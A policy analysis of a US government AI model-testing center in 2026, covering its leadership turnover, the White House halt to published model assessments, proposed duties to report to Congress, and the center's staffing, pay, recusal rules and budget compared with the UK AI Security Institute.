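Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and lasted four days, by Transformer's count. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign. The published accounts quote no official reason, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realizing he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Four days is too short for the center to have produced an unwelcome finding under him, so the request does not look like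 punishment for a test result.

Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over later that month. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. But the administration did not disclose why he resigned, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. An interim appointment explains why Fall would eventually leave, but not why he left before anyone had chosen a successor.

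Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head while he looked for a permanent one. The center still had no permanent director on 8 November, and Commerce does not appear to have named one by early December. By then Raman had run the center for more than four months, longer than Burns and Fall combined, while also running the rest of NIST.

### What happened to the testing and the reports

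In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the center's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer found no explanation for the removal. Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that White House officials ordered it while completing the president's executive order on advanced AI.

Trump signed that order on 2 June. About a week later, the same newspaper reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the center to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The center went on testing models and sharing results inside the government, but outside researchers and the public lost access to them.

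It is hard to tell whether the halt stopped the center from publishing anything about an American company. In late 2024, under Kelly, the center and its British counterpart published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The later assessments named in news reports are all of Chinese models. MeriTalk mentions a 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with American systems, and NDTV reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 assessments. The center may therefore have been publishing less about American models well before June.

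In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The Commerce Department has a poor record of answering such questions. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in October that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, 2026) quotes her letter but does not mention the center, so her complaint may not cover the August questions. Democrats will run the committee from January and can then vote to issue subpoenas.

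The center also had little influence on the year's biggest decisions about AI models. In June the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on national security grounds, and kept the restrictions for nearly three weeks. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer attributes it to a contest among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former AI adviser David Sacks. The center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. The tests appear to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer reports that the center played an equally small part in the government's decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

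In July the White House left the center out of Gold Eagle, a new program for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, although the Commerce Department itself took part. However, Transformer cites reports that the center would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing.

### Whether the turnover caused the changes

The table sets the main events beside the person who led the center at the time.

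| 2026 | Head | Event | Who decided, according to published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Fall | Removal of the testing agreements from the website | White House officials |
| June | Fall | Halt to published assessments | Cairncross and other officials |
| June | Fall | Restrictions on Anthropic's models | Commerce, under pressure from presidential advisers |
| July | Fall | Omission from Gold Eagle | The White House |
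| October | Raman | Plan to move three of the center's officials to the White House | The White House |

The center had a director during the first four of these events. He had run large government science programs and attended some of the talks about Anthropic, but more senior officials made the decisions. A vacancy therefore cannot explain why publication stopped, and publication did not resume after Fall left.

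Some of the pressure also began before Burns arrived. In January Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the center should focus on standards, because that was what NIST was "really good at". He supported making the center permanent in law, but did not envision it publishing reports on dangerous capabilities.

The turnover may still have done harm. Fall had been director for less than two months in June, in a job the department regarded as temporary, and was badly placed to resist an instruction from the White House. A director with several years in the post and allies in Congress might have won an exception for reports on Chinese models. Burns's removal also gave other candidates reason to fear that past work for the wrong company could end their appointment. The loss of senior researchers this year may have hurt the tests more than either director's departure.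 But the published record contains no evidence that the center canceled a test because of a change of director.

### The White House reporting line

On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story in The Information about a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. If that is right, the White House helped run the center from about the month when Burns arrived and left. A White House official said that poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI policy.

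On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, who asked not to be named, said the White House or Commerce had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The two stories may describe the same arrangement at different stages.

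Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. The critics have good reason to expect suppression, since Cairncross had already told the center to stop publishing and was now to supervise its staff. They have less evidence for alteration, since no published account describes an official changing a finding.

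Others expect the center to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. The June decisions support the claim about influence. The center had tested Anthropic's model and knew more about it than most of the people deciding what to do, but it had no part in the decisions. The argument about money is weaker, because the White House had asked Congress for $27 million for the center before either story appeared, and Congress still has to provide it.

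Both sides could be right, because the center could have more influence in private while the public learns less. On the evidence so far, this seems the most likely result.

An informal arrangement is also a problem because no document specifies who may edit or delay a report, and because the center depends on particular officials keeping their jobs. In November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* quotes a person familiar with the change as saying that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Senators had raised his lack of cybersecurity experience at his confirmation hearing but confirmed him. It is unclear whether Davies will take over his role in supervising the center.

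### What research finds about appointees and vacancies

The center's history is a single case with several causes tangled together. Political scientists have compared much larger numbers of programs.

David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) used grades that the White House budget office gave to federal programs under President George W. Bush. Budget examiners scored each program from 0 to 100 by answering questions about its purpose, planning, management and results. Lewis matched the scores of more than 600 programs to the backgrounds of the officials who ran the responsible bureaus. He then compared bureaus run by political appointees with those run by career managers, allowing for other differences between the programs.

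Programs under appointees scored roughly five points lower. The budget office's "moderately effective" band ran from 70 to 84, so five points was about a third of its width. The difference is modest but hard to attribute to biased grading, since a Republican White House had little reason to mark down its own appointees.

Lewis could explain part of the gap. Career managers had usually worked in the bureau before and stayed longer in the job, and both were associated with higher scores. Appointees had more education and more management experience outside government, but neither made a measurable difference to scores. By this standard Fall was a mixed choice, because he had long experience in federal science agencies but none at the center, and he stayed for three months.

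The study's comparison is limited because presidents do not assign managers at random and may send appointees to the programs that are hardest to run. Programs also score higher for clear goals and measurable results, so a program could score well even if its head suppressed an inconvenient report. The study is therefore evidence that career managers are better administrators than appointees, but it does not show whether they are better at protecting findings.

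It is similarly hard to tell whether vacancies harm an agency's work. *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Christopher Piper and David Lewis, 2023) combined records of empty posts with a survey of federal executives. Its results suggest that persistent vacancies go with worse performance, at least as executives judge it. But troubled agencies may also find it harder to attract a leader. *Control without Confirmation* (Christina Kinane, 2021) argues that presidents sometimes leave posts empty to serve their policy, for instance when they want an agency to do less. In such a case, the president's policy causes both the vacancy and the weak performance.

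These causes are hard to separate at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects federal civilian networks. The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. One nomination failed after Senator Rick Scott reportedly blocked it in a dispute over a Coast Guard shipbuilding contract, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir's LoSapio to Lead CISA*. House Democrats say the administration fired, sidelined or pushed out nearly 1,000 of the agency's employees over the same period. A confirmed director might have defended those employees or carried out the cuts more efficiently.

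### Two dismissals in August 2025

On 1 August 2025 Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics. Hours earlier her bureau had reported weak job growth for July and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump claimed that the numbers were rigged but offered no evidence. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer in January 2024 by 86 votes to 8 for a four-year term, but by law a commissioner serves that term "unless sooner removed".

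The bureau continued to publish unflattering figures. In September, under an acting commissioner from its career staff, it reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised its June figure to a loss. A few days later it estimated that it had overstated employment in March 2025 by 911,000 jobs.

The bureau's procedures probably explain this. Career staff compile the figures from large surveys by published methods, and the commissioner sees them only when they are nearly final. The bureau also announces its release dates in advance, so everyone would notice a missing report. A new commissioner could eventually have changed these practices. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report, and withdrew the nomination at the end of September amid doubts in the Senate. The requirement for Senate confirmation did not prevent McEntarfer's dismissal,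 but it may have kept out a successor who would have done more damage than her dismissal did.

Later in August the White House fired Susan Monarez, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. She was the first director to need confirmation, under a 2022 law. Monarez testified that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, had told her to approve his vaccine advisers' recommendations in advance and to dismiss senior scientists without cause. Kennedy denied demanding advance approval, and said he had asked for her resignation after she told him she was not trustworthy. The White House said she was not aligned with the president's agenda.

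The CDC's output changed after Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill, replaced Monarez as acting director. In November the agency rewrote a web page that had said vaccines do not cause autism. The new version said that claim was not based on evidence. In December O'Neill accepted a vote by the agency's vaccine advisers to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for all newborns. Monarez's dismissal was not the only cause, because Kennedy had replaced the whole panel of advisers in June, before she took office. But the panel's recommendations need the director's approval to become CDC policy, and Monarez had refused to promise that approval.

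Fixed terms and Senate confirmation did not keep these officials in their jobs. Their departures affected their agencies' work differently, largely because the jobs report could be published without the commissioner's consent, while a vaccine recommendation needed the director's. The AI testing center is closer to the CDC in this respect. It has a small staff and no public calendar of reports, and H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee's bill, would let the center's director decide whether to publish.

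### Duties to publish, sign-off and direct reports

A legal duty to publish would remove only some of that choice. The Pentagon's office for testing new weapons has such a duty, yet it removed all its public reports from its website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need an access card issued by the Defense Department. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered reductions in 2025 that cut the office's staff by about 74 percent and its budget by nearly 80 percent.

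The same excuse would be more plausible for AI tests, since a detailed account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards could help others do the same. A publication deadline could therefore be limited to a short result, such as the share of trials in which a model gave substantial help with a cyberattack. Congress would also need to decide who could sue if the center missed the deadline. Otherwise the center would risk only embarrassment by missing it, and that risk did not keep the weapons reports online.

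Having a career chief scientist sign the findings would copy a useful part of the labor bureau's arrangement, if the head could attach a disagreement but not edit the text. This would have helped little against the June halt, because officials stopped the reports from leaving the building and nobody has accused them of rewriting any. Sign-off can also become a bottleneck, since a Secretary could reassign the scientist and leave the post empty. The law should therefore name a deputy who can sign instead and require the department to tell Congress about any reassignment.

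Sending reports directly to Congress seems the best answer to a halt like the one in June. The center could send each full assessment to named committees and the Secretary at the same time, with classified parts going through secure channels. The committees would no longer depend on the department to answer their letters. Inspectors general have a weaker version of this power. When one reports an especially serious problem, the agency's head must pass the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments but not withhold it.

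Administrations of both parties have objected to laws that require officials to report to Congress without their superiors' clearance, and the Supreme Court's recent decision on the president's removal power may encourage such objections. Members of Congress could also ignore the reports, or keep them secret for their own reasons. But a president would find it harder to suppress a finding that several committees in both chambers already had.

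None of these duties would require the center to run a test. A head who wanted to avoid bad news could test fewer models or choose easier tasks. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a basic set of tests for every frontier model that a developer shares. But as long as sharing is voluntary, developers can respond to stricter publication rules by sharing less. As a compromise, the center could send the full results to Congress at once and delay the public summary until the model's release, when its developer would have less reason to object.

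## Recruiting and paying technical staff

The center has few people who could run a required set of tests. No official headcount appears to be public, but its $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people at a full cost of $350,000 each, so a staff of a few dozen is a fair guess.

### Who works there and who has left

NIST's job advertisements give some idea of what the center's technical staff do. In December 2025 NIST (2025) sought a research scientist, based in Washington or San Francisco, to improve the center's evaluation methods. It has also advertised for engineers to look for security flaws in AI agents and a biologist to lead chemical and biological evaluations. Other posts were on a "frontier assessment" team, which evaluates new models and follows progress abroad, and a team that studies how AI systems behave in real-world settings.

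Senior people have left, but the number is hard to establish. ABC News reported "departures" in November, and only the directors' departures are well documented.

The center's best-known researcher, Paul Christiano, appears to have stayed in a reduced role. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later became the center's head of AI safety, responsible for designing and conducting tests of frontier models. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation said he was still a senior technical adviser at the center but would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations, the work the center had hired him to do.

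### The gap in pay

The December vacancy offered $120,579 to $195,200 a year. NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026), posted two months later, offered $121,785 to $197,200. The top figure in each range is the legal salary cap for most federal civil servants, so a manager could not simply offer a good candidate more.

In 2025, AI companies commonly advertised base salaries above $300,000, plus shares, for experienced researchers. A tester paid the federal maximum would earn less than two-thirds of that base salary and receive no shares. Kratsios told Congress in July that the experts the center needs could easily earn more elsewhere. According to FedScoop, he wanted people to come for "tours of duty".

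Some people do accept the lower pay. Transformer describes the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. But an office with $100 million could afford roughly 285 people, and finding that many who will take a large pay cut for interesting work is much harder than finding 28.

### Hiring routes

The government can bring in a specialist in several ways, and most of them do nothing about pay.

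| Route | What it permits | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civil service | A permanent or fixed-term job after an open competition | The normal pay ceiling; US citizens only at NIST |
| Direct hire | The same job without the usual ranking of applicants | The normal pay ceiling |
| Temporary expert | Specialist work for up to a year, or now and then | A daily rate, usually capped near the top of the general pay scale |
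| University exchange | The loan of a researcher who stays on the university's payroll | Two years, extendable to four |
| Great American AI Act draft | Scientists, engineers and other professionals in any number, outside the normal hiring rules | About $292,000 a year |

NIST already uses direct hire for the center, citing a "severe shortage of candidates". The agent security post was open for only about three weeks. OpenAI has proposed giving the center the flexible hiring powers that Congress created for the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor factories. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the proposal, Khan (2026) objects that these powers would speed up hiring but would not close the pay gap.

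University exchanges are useful because a professor can keep a salary above the federal ceiling. A NIST program also places research associates through universities. NIST's *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)* lists one such post at $60,000 to $120,000, which suits junior researchers better than people who lead tests. Someone on a university's payroll also could not make decisions that the law reserves for federal officials, such as whether to license an assessor.

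The exchange law does not cover for-profit companies, so a company's engineer would normally have to become a federal employee. A criminal statute generally bars the company from supplementing the engineer's government salary.

The discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives is the only route in the table that would raise pay by much. It would let the Secretary of Commerce appoint technical staff regardless of the usual laws on hiring, job grades and pay, and pay them up to the Vice President's official salary. NIST's statute already grants a similar power, limited to 15 people, and the draft would delete that limit. But the center's new power would expire with the rest of its section after three years, so an expert hired in the second year would have no assurance of the same salary two years later.

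Letting a Secretary skip the usual competition to hire a leading biologist also creates a political risk, because the Secretary can use the same authority to hire a loyal campaign worker. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring a panel of career scientists to certify each candidate's expertise.

MeriTalk reports that the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would widen the power to hire AI experts and provide for audits of temporary fellows. The FRONTIER Act has no hiring clause, so its Under Secretary would have to recruit under the ordinary pay ceiling. NIST's 15 places for experts would help only if NIST hired the experts and lent them out.

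### Hiring from the companies under test

Khan points out that a credible evaluator has to hire from frontier developers, because hardly anyone else has the skills. She therefore thinks a revolving door is nearly unavoidable, and notes that OpenAI's proposal includes no rules on recusal or cooling-off periods.

Existing ethics rules bar federal employees from working on matters that would affect their own finances, those of an organization on whose board they sit, or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. They also generally bar new employees from matters involving a former employer for a year. NIST requires its lead biologist to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and then every year.

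Recusal is a serious problem for a small office. If three of the center's five biology testers came from the same developer, only the other two could test that developer's next model in the year after the three arrived. Shares make the problem last longer, since a tester who holds them may have to sell them or stay away from the company's models permanently, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

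Christiano's case is more awkward because he holds both posts at once. His recusal from OpenAI matters is roughly what the law requires. The wider recusal seems sensible, since a bad result for a rival could benefit OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so he is plainly willing to criticize the company. But a conflict rule has to work for people whose candor nobody can check, and outsiders reading a finding about another developer's model should not have to wonder whether a board member's advice was biased.

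Staff who return to industry pose a harder problem. If most testers stay for two years, as Kratsios's tours of duty imply, many will write findings about a company while considering it as their next employer. Existing law restricts former officials from lobbying the government on matters they handled, but it does not stop them from taking a job at a company they tested.

Barring staff for six months from joining a company whose models they have tested would help, though it would also put off recruits. The government could pay departing staff during those six months. At the top salary, that is $98,600 per person, so ten departures a year would cost about $1 million before benefits. That is a tenth of the center's appropriation but only 1 percent of a $100 million budget.

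### Weaker job protection

The government has traditionally offered job security in return for lower pay, but that security has weakened. Under an April 2025 executive order, new employees generally lose their jobs at the end of their probation unless the agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest. In early 2026, the federal personnel office completed a rule that lets the president move jobs that influence policy into a category where employees can be dismissed much more easily, without the usual appeal.

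Running a test probably does not influence policy, but the December research post also involved helping to write technical guidelines, which might. No published account indicates that the administration has reclassified the center's staff. Reclassification could still weaken technical independence, because a tester who can be dismissed without appeal has more reason to soften an unwelcome result. The draft Great American AI Act would override the laws on hiring and pay but does not mention dismissal, so it would not settle whether testers can be dismissed this way.

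### What different budgets would buy

The following illustrative figures assume a cost of $350,000 per person, which covers salary, benefits and overheads but not computing, secure facilities or travel. The last column assumes that everyone earns the higher maximum in the draft, which adds about $95,000 per person.

| Annual budget | Staff at $350,000 each | Staff at $445,000 each |
|---|---|---|
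| $10 million | 28 | 22 |
| $20 million | 57 | 44 |
| $100 million | 285 | 224 |

The White House's fiscal 2027 request includes a $16 million increase and 34 AI positions, which suggests $350,000 per position is about right. If all 34 were at the center, they would cost $11.9 million at that rate, leaving about $4 million for computing and everything else.

If five developers were large enough for every duty in the FRONTIER Act to apply to them, the proposed office would receive 20 quarterly risk summaries and ten assessments a year. With $10 million, it might assign six people to the regulations, four to licensing, four to the summaries and assessments, and four to legal and administrative work. Keeping one person on duty day and night for incident reports would take about five more. That makes 23, which leaves five technical experts to judge whether the private assessors' methods are sound.

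With $20 million, the same office would have 34 experts. With $100 million, it would have 262, or about 167 if it spent a third of the money on computing, facilities and travel. The bill does not require the office to test models itself, so $100 million looks generous unless the office also takes over the center's testing, in which case it looks much less so.

Khan thinks scarce experts and classified computing facilities would strain a $100 million budget more than ordinary computing power would, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. This seems right for short tests, but running many long trials of AI agents could make computing a larger share of the cost.

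### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. In July, Transformer put the institute's funding at almost six times the center's and its staff at more than three times the center's. In November, the Associated Press put the institute's budget at about eight times the center's.

Transformer and the Associated Press reported different ratios mostly because they counted American funding differently. Transformer included the technology loan, which brought the center's funding to about $15 million, while the Associated Press used only the $10 million appropriation. Their ratios imply similar British budgets, just under $90 million for Transformer and about $80 million for the Associated Press. The institute has given its own funding as £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10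 million. Rounding and exchange rates could account for the remaining difference.

The institute seems to recruit staff without paying much more than the center. Its research vacancies in 2025 offered up to about £145,000 ($193,000), slightly below the American ceiling of $197,200. It reaches that figure by adding a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. Salaries are generally lower in London, so the offer is probably more attractive there than the American maximum is in San Francisco. The institute also has almost twice as much money per employee as the center, so it can spend more on computing and outside research.

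The institute's legal status is no stronger than the center's, since it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no direct power over developers. Yet Transformer reports that it has more influence across government than the center. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In their published safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, developers credit the institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the center with none. The center may have disclosed weaknesses privately, so the published reports are not a full measure of its work. Still, the comparison suggests that money and political support can make an office considerably more effective even without a statute, at least while the support lasts.

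### Deadlines and the evaluator's capacity

OpenAI's June proposal would require the center to evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend changes but could not block a release. If a shortage of staff or equipment caused it to miss a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan argues that the requirement's force would therefore depend on the center's capacity and would be weakest when the center was busiest.

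An office with enough testers for a year's releases could still miss deadlines if several models arrived at once. Suppose it has 20 testers in four equal teams, and each team needs four weeks per model. Over 44 working weeks, they could test 44 models, so 24 releases a year would take just over half their time. But if six models arrived in the same week with a 30-day deadline, the teams would finish four on time and the other two about four weeks late. The office would need 30 testers to finish all six on time.

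OpenAI's proposal partly addresses the objection by starting mandatory evaluations only once the center has enough expertise and capacity, and by adding new duties gradually. A deadline also protects developers from an office that delays a model indefinitely because it is short of staff or because a politician dislikes the company. But capacity can shrink after mandatory evaluations begin. Appropriators could weaken the requirement by cutting the budget, and developers could weaken it by releasing models at the same time.

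A drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its deadline, so drug companies lose from a shortage of reviewers. OpenAI's proposal has a different default, under which a developer that disliked testing would benefit from a shortage of testers.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission when the office misses a deadline. One 30-day extension would have covered both late models in the illustration. It would also give developers some reason to support the office's budget, since a staff shortage would delay them too. It would not help an office that lost most of its testers, because the office would miss the second deadline as well.
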